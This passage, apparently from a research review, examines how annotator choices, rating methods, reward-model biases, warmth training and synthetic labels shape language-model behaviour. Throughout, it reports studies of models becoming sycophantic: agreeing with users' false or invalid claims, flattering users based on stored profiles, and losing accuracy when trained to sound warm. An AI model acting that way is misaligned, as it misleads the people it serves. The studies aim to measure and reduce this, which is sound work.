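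Inconsistent annotators can bias even a large dataset if their scores differ systematically from those of consistent annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap.

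The gap also doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who scores nearly everything at 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit may produce part of the relationship. Inattention could explain some of the inconsistency, although annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. Both datasets consist of scores, and people may be more consistent when they choose between two answers side by side.

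Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't screen for consistency when they recruit annotators. To check for it, they would have to repeat some items in the task, which Ghafouri and colleagues consider affordable even where full testing is not.

### Disagreement as information

An annotator who contradicts their own earlier judgement poses a different problem from two annotators who disagree. Two careful people may rank the same answers differently because one cares more about brevity and the other about warmth. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They distinguish such disagreement from errors such as misread instructions, which better training and interfaces can reduce.

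Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite from Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the *Verbalized Sampling* group). Pure error accounted for less than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet major public datasets either use one annotator per example or combine several votes into one label. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators the way pollsters recruit respondents, with quotas that match the target population, and publishing every individual label. HelpSteer2 originally contained only the mean of its annotators' scores, but its builders later released the individual scores.

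Majority voting gives a minority less influence than its size would suggest. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer blunt answers to diplomatic ones. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair of answers, 30% of the labels favour the blunt answer. If three annotators vote on each pair and the developer records the majority's choice, that share falls to 22%. With five it is 16%, and with fifteen it is 5%. Adding annotators therefore makes each label a more reliable record of the majority view, but makes the dataset less representative of the population. If the minority is a social group, its preferences can largely disappear from the data. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), who found that majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

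A label that records only a single winner can also leave out other answers that most people accept. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In their experiment, 20 Malaysians took part, and three of them judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%, a majority accepted at least two answers. The answer in third position was the single winner on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73.

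The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support is weaker evidence of reasoned acceptance than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. Their written justifications are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found in them coherent local, practical and cultural reasons for accepting answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

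Showing annotators the same items again would help determine how much disagreement to keep. If the 30% who prefer blunt answers do so again a month later, they probably hold a real minority preference, but if their choices change at random, there is little to preserve. But filtering by consistency can remove a viewpoint as well as noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so dropping them moved the dataset toward a stricter standard of harm.

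### Do annotators reward agreement with the user?

The best-known content audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Users are often right, and an annotator who prefers the agreeing answer in those cases is rewarding accuracy, though many researchers have since attributed sycophancy to human feedback.

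The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of agreement. An LLM judge first classified the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The judge matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples and an expert panel on 93% of another 99.

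Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the judge to three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users comparing answers that usually came from different models. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values, and its annotators, from five countries, chose among four answers. The team split these four-way choices into pairs for comparison. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances.

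The main measure is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. This margin was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. Using two other LLM judges gave margins in the same direction.

These margins look small partly because many pairs were tied on agreeableness: 40% in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Where the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The split by type of claim shows larger differences:

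| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
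| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's view of themselves | too few | too few | −7.7 |

In HH-RLHF, the margin was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as expected if annotators mainly reward warranted agreement. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with a margin of +23.4 points on invalid moral claims. This means that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the untied comparisons, the rate assumed in the worked example on sycophancy. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

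Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category with more than 100 examples. In a category with only slightly more than 100, Chatbot Arena's +23.4 would have a standard error of six to ten points, and Community Alignment's −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero.

The audit also doesn't show why the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's users were judging answers to their own questions, and people may be more likely to reward answers that validate their own moral views than answers that validate a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared mistakes is consistent with this. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A stronger model that was also more agreeable would win votes in Chatbot Arena even if voters didn't care about agreement.

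### From labels to a trained model

An audit shows what a model could learn from the labels, but what it does learn also depends on which patterns the reward model picks up. Suppose 80% of users' claims in a dataset are valid, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the claim is valid and 40% of the time when it is false. A reward model that can distinguish valid claims from false ones will learn to score the agreeing answer 0.85 higher than the alternative on valid claims and 0.41 lower on false ones. For a reward model that can't distinguish them, agreement wins 64% of all comparisons, so it will learn to score the agreeing answer 0.58 higher on every claim. The same labels would therefore train one model to correct false beliefs and another to endorse them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note this danger for datasets in which most claims are valid.

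Conversely, if agreeing answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length and ignore agreement. Under the amplification theorem, the change in a model's behaviour also depends on how often it agreed before training and how strongly training optimises for reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge's grading instructions can produce sycophancy, though they did not train a model on the audited labels. From 3,602 values that had appeared in real chatbot conversations, they selected 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric had a counterpart that prioritised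 the opposite value.

The team used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge scores them. Each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Because of this division, a rubric that gives the answers only slightly different scores can change the model about as much as one that gives them widely different scores.

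After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the selected values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was positive for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and showed no sign of levelling off. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, about two points below the rate for the selected values. For 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative, so a typical rubric need not encourage sycophancy. The experiment shows that an innocent-sounding instruction can encourage it, at least in one small model.

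Information about a user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test prompts with and without a one-paragraph description of the user. The description increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points and by as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect, and a long technical conversation before the prompt slightly reduced agreement. A deployed chatbot may therefore flatter its users because of stored information about them, as well as because of the labels used to train it.

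## Experiments that alter raters, labels or tone and retrain the model

To test whether a feature of the training data causes a bias, researchers make two versions of a dataset that differ in that feature, train the same starting model on each and compare the results. This gives the most direct evidence of cause. However, changing one feature often changes others, such as the number of examples or the length of the answers, so the experiment needs a control condition that accounts for those differences.

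### Ratings from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators' demographics affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The 1,761 answers were all about gender and came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering.

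Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For example, if a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man would have a 45% chance. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

The team then used DPO to train seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The share of answers showing emotional awareness was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives',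 and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

The choice of raters therefore had a measurable effect on the models. It is less clear whether one group's ratings produced better models, because GPT-4o mini judged the results. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those White or liberal raters would give, models trained on those raters' ratings will score higher simply because they match the judge. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini 85% of the time on average, but such a small check can't show which group's standards its scores match most closely.

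### Disagreement and rating scales

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters fixed and varied the method for combining their ratings. About three people had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed on about 85% of answers. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the same models before training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
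|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. But averaging also discards the disagreement, and it achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating. Majority voting may instead have done little better than using one rater because the team broke ties at random when three people gave three different ratings. The result for unanimous ratings may be weak because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers had them.

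The rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with binary ones. All participants used the five-point scale, and the team merged categories afterwards to create the other two. The binary version also dropped every neutral rating, so it had fewer examples. The comparison therefore shows the effect of discarding detail from five-point ratings. People asked for a yes or no might have answered differently.

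### Regional preferences in neutral conversations

Ali and colleagues had people rate the same qualities that the team later measured in the models. Annotators' opinions might also reach a model through choices unrelated to those opinions. Researchers at Stanford University tested this using PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot answers described earlier. They took about 600 preference pairs from annotators in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), all from conversations with no assigned moral or political topic. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small open model, on each country's pairs.

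The team then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers in each country. If opinions had passed through the neutral conversations, each model should have matched its own country best. There was no reliable evidence of this. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a model's advantage on its own country over the other three was +0.022 for the United States, +0.021 for the United Kingdom, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile, and every confidence interval included zero. All four models matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74, perhaps because the starting model already did.

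The two models differed slightly in style. In 290 answers to neutral prompts, the American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. Only these three of the 22 features showed a statistically reliable difference, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier that used all 22 features identified which model wrote an answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the American model, which wrote 150 of the 290 answers.

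This null result doesn't rule out such transfer in larger models. Six hundred pairs may be too few to change a model's opinions, whatever the topic. The experiment had no positive control, such as another copy trained on PRISM's political conversations, to show whether the method could detect a transfer. It also used human choices between answers, and model-written data may carry unrelated traits more easily.

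### Length, lists and jargon in reward models

Other experiments change the answers in the pairs and leave the raters alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may favour: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate a feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen it, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that GPT-4o's other habits would appear in both. One example of a jargon pair answers the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?":

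- **Plain:** "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight."
- **With jargon:** Physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

The second answer is also longer, so even this pair differs in more than one feature.

The team made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements per pair. They then scored the answers with four public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also favoured vague answers much more than people did. They favoured structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. They favoured sycophantic answers less often than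 people did.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Part of this disagreement comes from noise in the human judgements. The published agreement rates imply that all three people made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, but these people could also declare a tie, so the comparison is rough. For these two features, even a perfect reward model would often disagree with the majority of three people.

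Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models could have learned to favour both features from these labels. The labels explain less of the models' preference for length and vagueness. These features had about the same correlation with being chosen in the training pairs as in the new human judgements, and people in the new study tended to reject long answers. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. A reward model can therefore favour a feature that doesn't correlate positively with being chosen in its training data, perhaps because the feature occurs alongside others that do.

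### Repairing a reward model with rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered examples to the training data to break the link between a feature and the label. They started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them, sometimes mixing in a few hundred ordinary examples. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed.

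The table shows the percentage-point changes in how often the reward models preferred the feature and how often they disagreed with people, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
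| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. It reduced the models' preference for long answers, but there is little evidence that this made them agree more with people on individual pairs. Agreement may have fallen slightly for structure and sycophancy. The models had not favoured these features more than people did, so reducing the preference moved it away from the human rate.

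This overcorrection happens because the feature always appears in the rejected answer of the new pairs. The model learns to penalise the feature rather than to ignore it or to recognise when a list is useful. The rejected answer had also lost to the chosen one before GPT-4o altered it, so the label reflects the original difference in quality as well as the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the repaired reward models with the same models before the extra training. A control group trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs would show how much of the change came from the altered answers. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The researchers did not use the repaired models to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

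### Training models to sound warm

Changing the tone of example answers can affect the accuracy of a model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot answer to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring, informal language while keeping the facts and approximate length the same. They also included reassuring users and validating their feelings, so the treatment involved more than a friendly tone.

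The team used SFT to train five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Before and after training, they tested each model on 500 questions from each of three datasets (trivia, common misconceptions and medicine) and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human ones.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

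Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user expressed neither a wrong belief nor emotion, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. A wrong belief therefore added about four points to a loss of accuracy that was present without it.

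### What caused the warm models' errors

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' increase in errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause. The fifth, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test MMLU. Warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

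In the most informative control, the team rewrote the same chatbot answers in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style and trained "cold" versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and test, error rates fell by as much as 13 points or rose by as much as 3. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of test conditions. If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to reduce accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

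But the cold style may itself improve accuracy, which could hide damage from the conversations. Training on the original, unrewritten answers would separate the two effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used controls trained on the same data and reached a different conclusion. It attributes much of the loss after SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations, to distribution shift. This means that the conversations differed from the model's earlier training data, whether or not the answers were made warmer. The effects of warmth also varied by task, model and training method.

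The two papers agree that accuracy can fall after this kind of fine-tuning, but disagree about how much of the fall is due to warmth. Some trade-off between warmth and accuracy may remain even if distribution shift explains most of the fall. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic but weakened their factual recall and their honesty about beliefs.

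### Whether fixing one bias creates another

Features of an answer tend to occur together, so removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose annotators care only about length and choose the longer answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. Suppose also that exactly one answer in each pair contains a list, and that this answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Answers with lists then win 64% of comparisons. A reward model that can't use length will learn to give answers with lists a 0.57-point lead, even though the annotators didn't care about lists. A developer who then checks only for length bias will miss the new bias towards lists.

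Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are only a partial test of this. When they trained reward models on altered pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together, all three preferences fell. The preference for longer answers dropped from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%. This shows that developers can reduce several biases at once. But for the combined training, they reported results on only those three features, so we can't tell whether the models came to rely more on lists, flattery or something else.

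Training on ratings of one quality can also improve another. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 6.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 8.3 points from training on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.15, so the two sets of labels evidently overlap. But the differences between demographic groups did not carry over in this way. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

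In both the warmth experiment and the Meta study of grading rubrics, training models for a socially desirable quality also made them agree more with users who were wrong. Testing only for that quality would have missed this, so developers need to measure accuracy and sycophancy even when they intend to change only the tone.

### From small open models to large ones

Researchers usually run these experiments on small open models because retraining a large one is expensive. The warmth study gives the best evidence that such results can carry over to larger models, since error rates rose in all five models it tested, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. It also shows a risk of relying on small models, because Llama 8B's errors are harder to attribute to warmth. It was the only model to lose much general knowledge, and the cold control did not include it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond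 differently.

The other experiments provide less evidence about size. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly report averages over four reward models, which could share a bias because they were trained on the same collection. Ali and colleagues found consistent demographic effects across seven models, but all seven were "uncensored" versions, so they probably had more toxicity to remove than a commercial chatbot. Side effects on general knowledge varied between the seven models. Training only on unanimous ratings lowered Qwen3 14B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions by 5.5 points and raised that of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.3.

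The training method can matter more than the raters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the Meta study, reduced it by only 0.020. Commercial developers also train on far more data, in several stages, so other data could dilute the effect of a few thousand biased examples, or later training could amplify it.

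## Human and AI preference labels compared at equal cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the annotators' probability of preferring an answer with an LLM judge's. Any consistent difference between the two probabilities biases the labels, but a synthetic pair can cost less than a hundredth as much as a human one. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to weigh a possible bias against a far larger dataset.

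### How to build a synthetic preference pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, set a pattern for open models that many later pipelines follow. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer, guided by a principle such as honesty. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written description of each score and had to explain its ratings. Of any two answers to a prompt, the one with the higher average score becomes the chosen answer.

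Some of these steps are meant to limit bias. Scoring the four answers together makes the judge more likely to apply one standard to all of them. The pool includes large and small models from the same series, which tend to share a style. If that style appears in both good and bad answers, the labels are less likely to favour the style itself. However, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote answers, so it graded one of its own answers on about a quarter of the prompts.

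A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human preference data to its training raised this to 71.0%, but three of the four test sets came from the same collections as the added data. On the fourth, which neither model had trained on, the two models scored 65.1% and 65.2%.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the same basic steps but chooses which answers to compare as the dataset grows. A group of small neural networks predicts the reward of each of 30 candidate answers, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. The pipeline selects two answers, an LLM judge labels them, and the networks train on the new labels before the next batch. One of the best selection rules draws a plausible score for each answer from its predicted range, then pairs the answers with the highest and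 lowest of those scores.

This rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 of the selected pairs improved a model more than 60,000 random ones. The method needs fewer judgements but no less computation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. More than half of its advantage over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers. Improvement on that benchmark could partly reflect biases that its judge shares with the one that labelled the training pairs.

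Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the probabilities to cancel the effect of position. Banerjee and colleagues asked for 32 verdicts with the responses in random order and kept the majority choice.

### Relabelling the same answers

Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced AI feedback in a method called Constitutional AI, but they trained their reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels, so their results don't show how the two compare. Lee and colleagues at Google compared them directly by having the company's PaLM 2 model relabel pairs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a small language model with reinforcement learning, and asked people to judge the results.

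| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained, the trained model beat the SFT model on summaries 68% of the time.

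This is strong evidence about the labels, because both conditions used the same prompts and answers and people judged the outcome. It doesn't show which labels are the better use of a budget, because Lee and colleagues gave both conditions the same number of pairs, even though they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their models also date from 2023.

### What the same money buys

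In a November 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared human and AI preference labels at equal cost. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. The human-labelled pairs for helpfulness came mainly from HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines. Those for summarisation came from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries.

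For each synthetic pair, the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 wrote a conversation or a post as a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two candidate answers to it. Filters removed about half of the raw examples, including near-duplicates and texts much longer or shorter than those in the human datasets. Qwen3 32B then judged the remaining pairs.

At commercial prices, generating and judging the data cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Judging accounted for nearly all of this. For helpfulness, the 32 votes per pair cost $1,053 in total, while generating the data cost about $16. Individual votes matched the majority choice 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summarisation, so a developer could save most of the cost by buying fewer votes, with only slightly noisier labels.

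The price of human labels is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues assumed $1.30 per pair, based on a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. That project cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. At the $17 to $20 an hour reported for one freelance annotator, $1.30 pays for about four minutes of work. At $150 an hour for a specialist, it pays for 31 seconds. The main pattern held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but expert labels could cost far more.

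| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

For each source and budget, the team trained a model with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs, using LoRA for both. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers from existing human-labelled datasets. The main measure is the win rate, the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

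### Early gains and a ceiling

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the team tested both. On helpfulness, models gained most of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data and then levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. The share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, so the extra training had visibly damaged its writing.

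With HelpSteer3, the models stayed close to their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

On summarisation, models trained on human data never matched the win rates of those trained on synthetic data. Llama's win rate peaked at 72% with synthetic data and reached 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen's began at 41%, fell to 20% after 230 human-labelled pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. After 12,000 pairs, which would cost $15,600, it was 53%, still lower than with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

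On summarisation, 10,000 synthetic pairs cost about $194, and most of the improvement from synthetic data had come by $100. Synthetic data therefore did better even when the number of pairs was about the same, so price alone can't explain the result. But on helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs produced better versions of Llama and Qwen than any amount of synthetic data the team tried.

The two sources differed in their SFT answers as well as their labels. In the synthetic condition, SFT taught the base models to imitate Tulu 3, which had already learned to answer as an assistant. In the human condition for summarisation, they imitated summaries from TL;DR, many of which lack a final full stop. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference when they changed only the labels, so much of the gap in the newer study may come from who wrote the answers.

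Banerjee and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the quality of the synthetic data, which all came from one small generator and one judge. A stronger generator, or several different teachers, might raise it. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and full fine-tuning of larger models could give different curves.

### Mixing the two sources

Human labels cost so much more than synthetic ones that it is hard to mix the two evenly. If a developer spends 90% of a helpfulness budget on human labels, the dataset still contains about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested splits of a $13,000 budget that put 95% to 99% of the money into human labels.

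In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better single source, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summarisation was 52% to 56% with mixed data and 59% with human data alone. For Qwen on helpfulness, one of the two training runs slightly beat the best human-only result at two of the splits, but the average of the runs did not.

These mixtures left out very little human data. The 95% split for helpfulness contained 9,500 human pairs, only 500 fewer than the human-only dataset, plus about 64,000 synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic pairs must therefore have done most of the harm. Models learn different styles from the two sources, which may be part of the reason. On summarisation, answers averaged 92 tokens after training on synthetic data and 213 after training on human data, but only 37 after training on a mixture.

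Lee and colleagues also found that combining human and AI labels gave no gain over human labels alone. Neither result rules out better ways of combining them, such as using people only for pairs on which the AI judge is unreliable. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work that uses a small sample of human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, with mathematical guarantees that the method can recover people's preferences.

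### Preferences inferred from Reddit votes

Human data can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit. A comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on SHP than before.

Reddit scores reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, so the labels may explain the weaker results. The team tried restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, keeping only pairs with a large difference in score, and using one pair per post. None of the three models matched those trained on HelpSteer3, and the team concluded that the preference signal was probably the problem.

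In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues also tried SHP. After they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement over SFT. The forum comments themselves may therefore be poor examples for a chatbot, whether humans or an AI label them.

In the paper's main text, a third human source, HH-RLHF, fell between SHP and HelpSteer3. But according to an appendix, the team used HH-RLHF only for evaluation and as a template for the synthetic conversations, so the result is hard to interpret.

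### Self-preference and preference leakage

All the win rates in the budget study depend on an LLM judge. Such judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. Preference leakage is a less direct version, in which a judge favours a student model trained on text from the judge or a related model.

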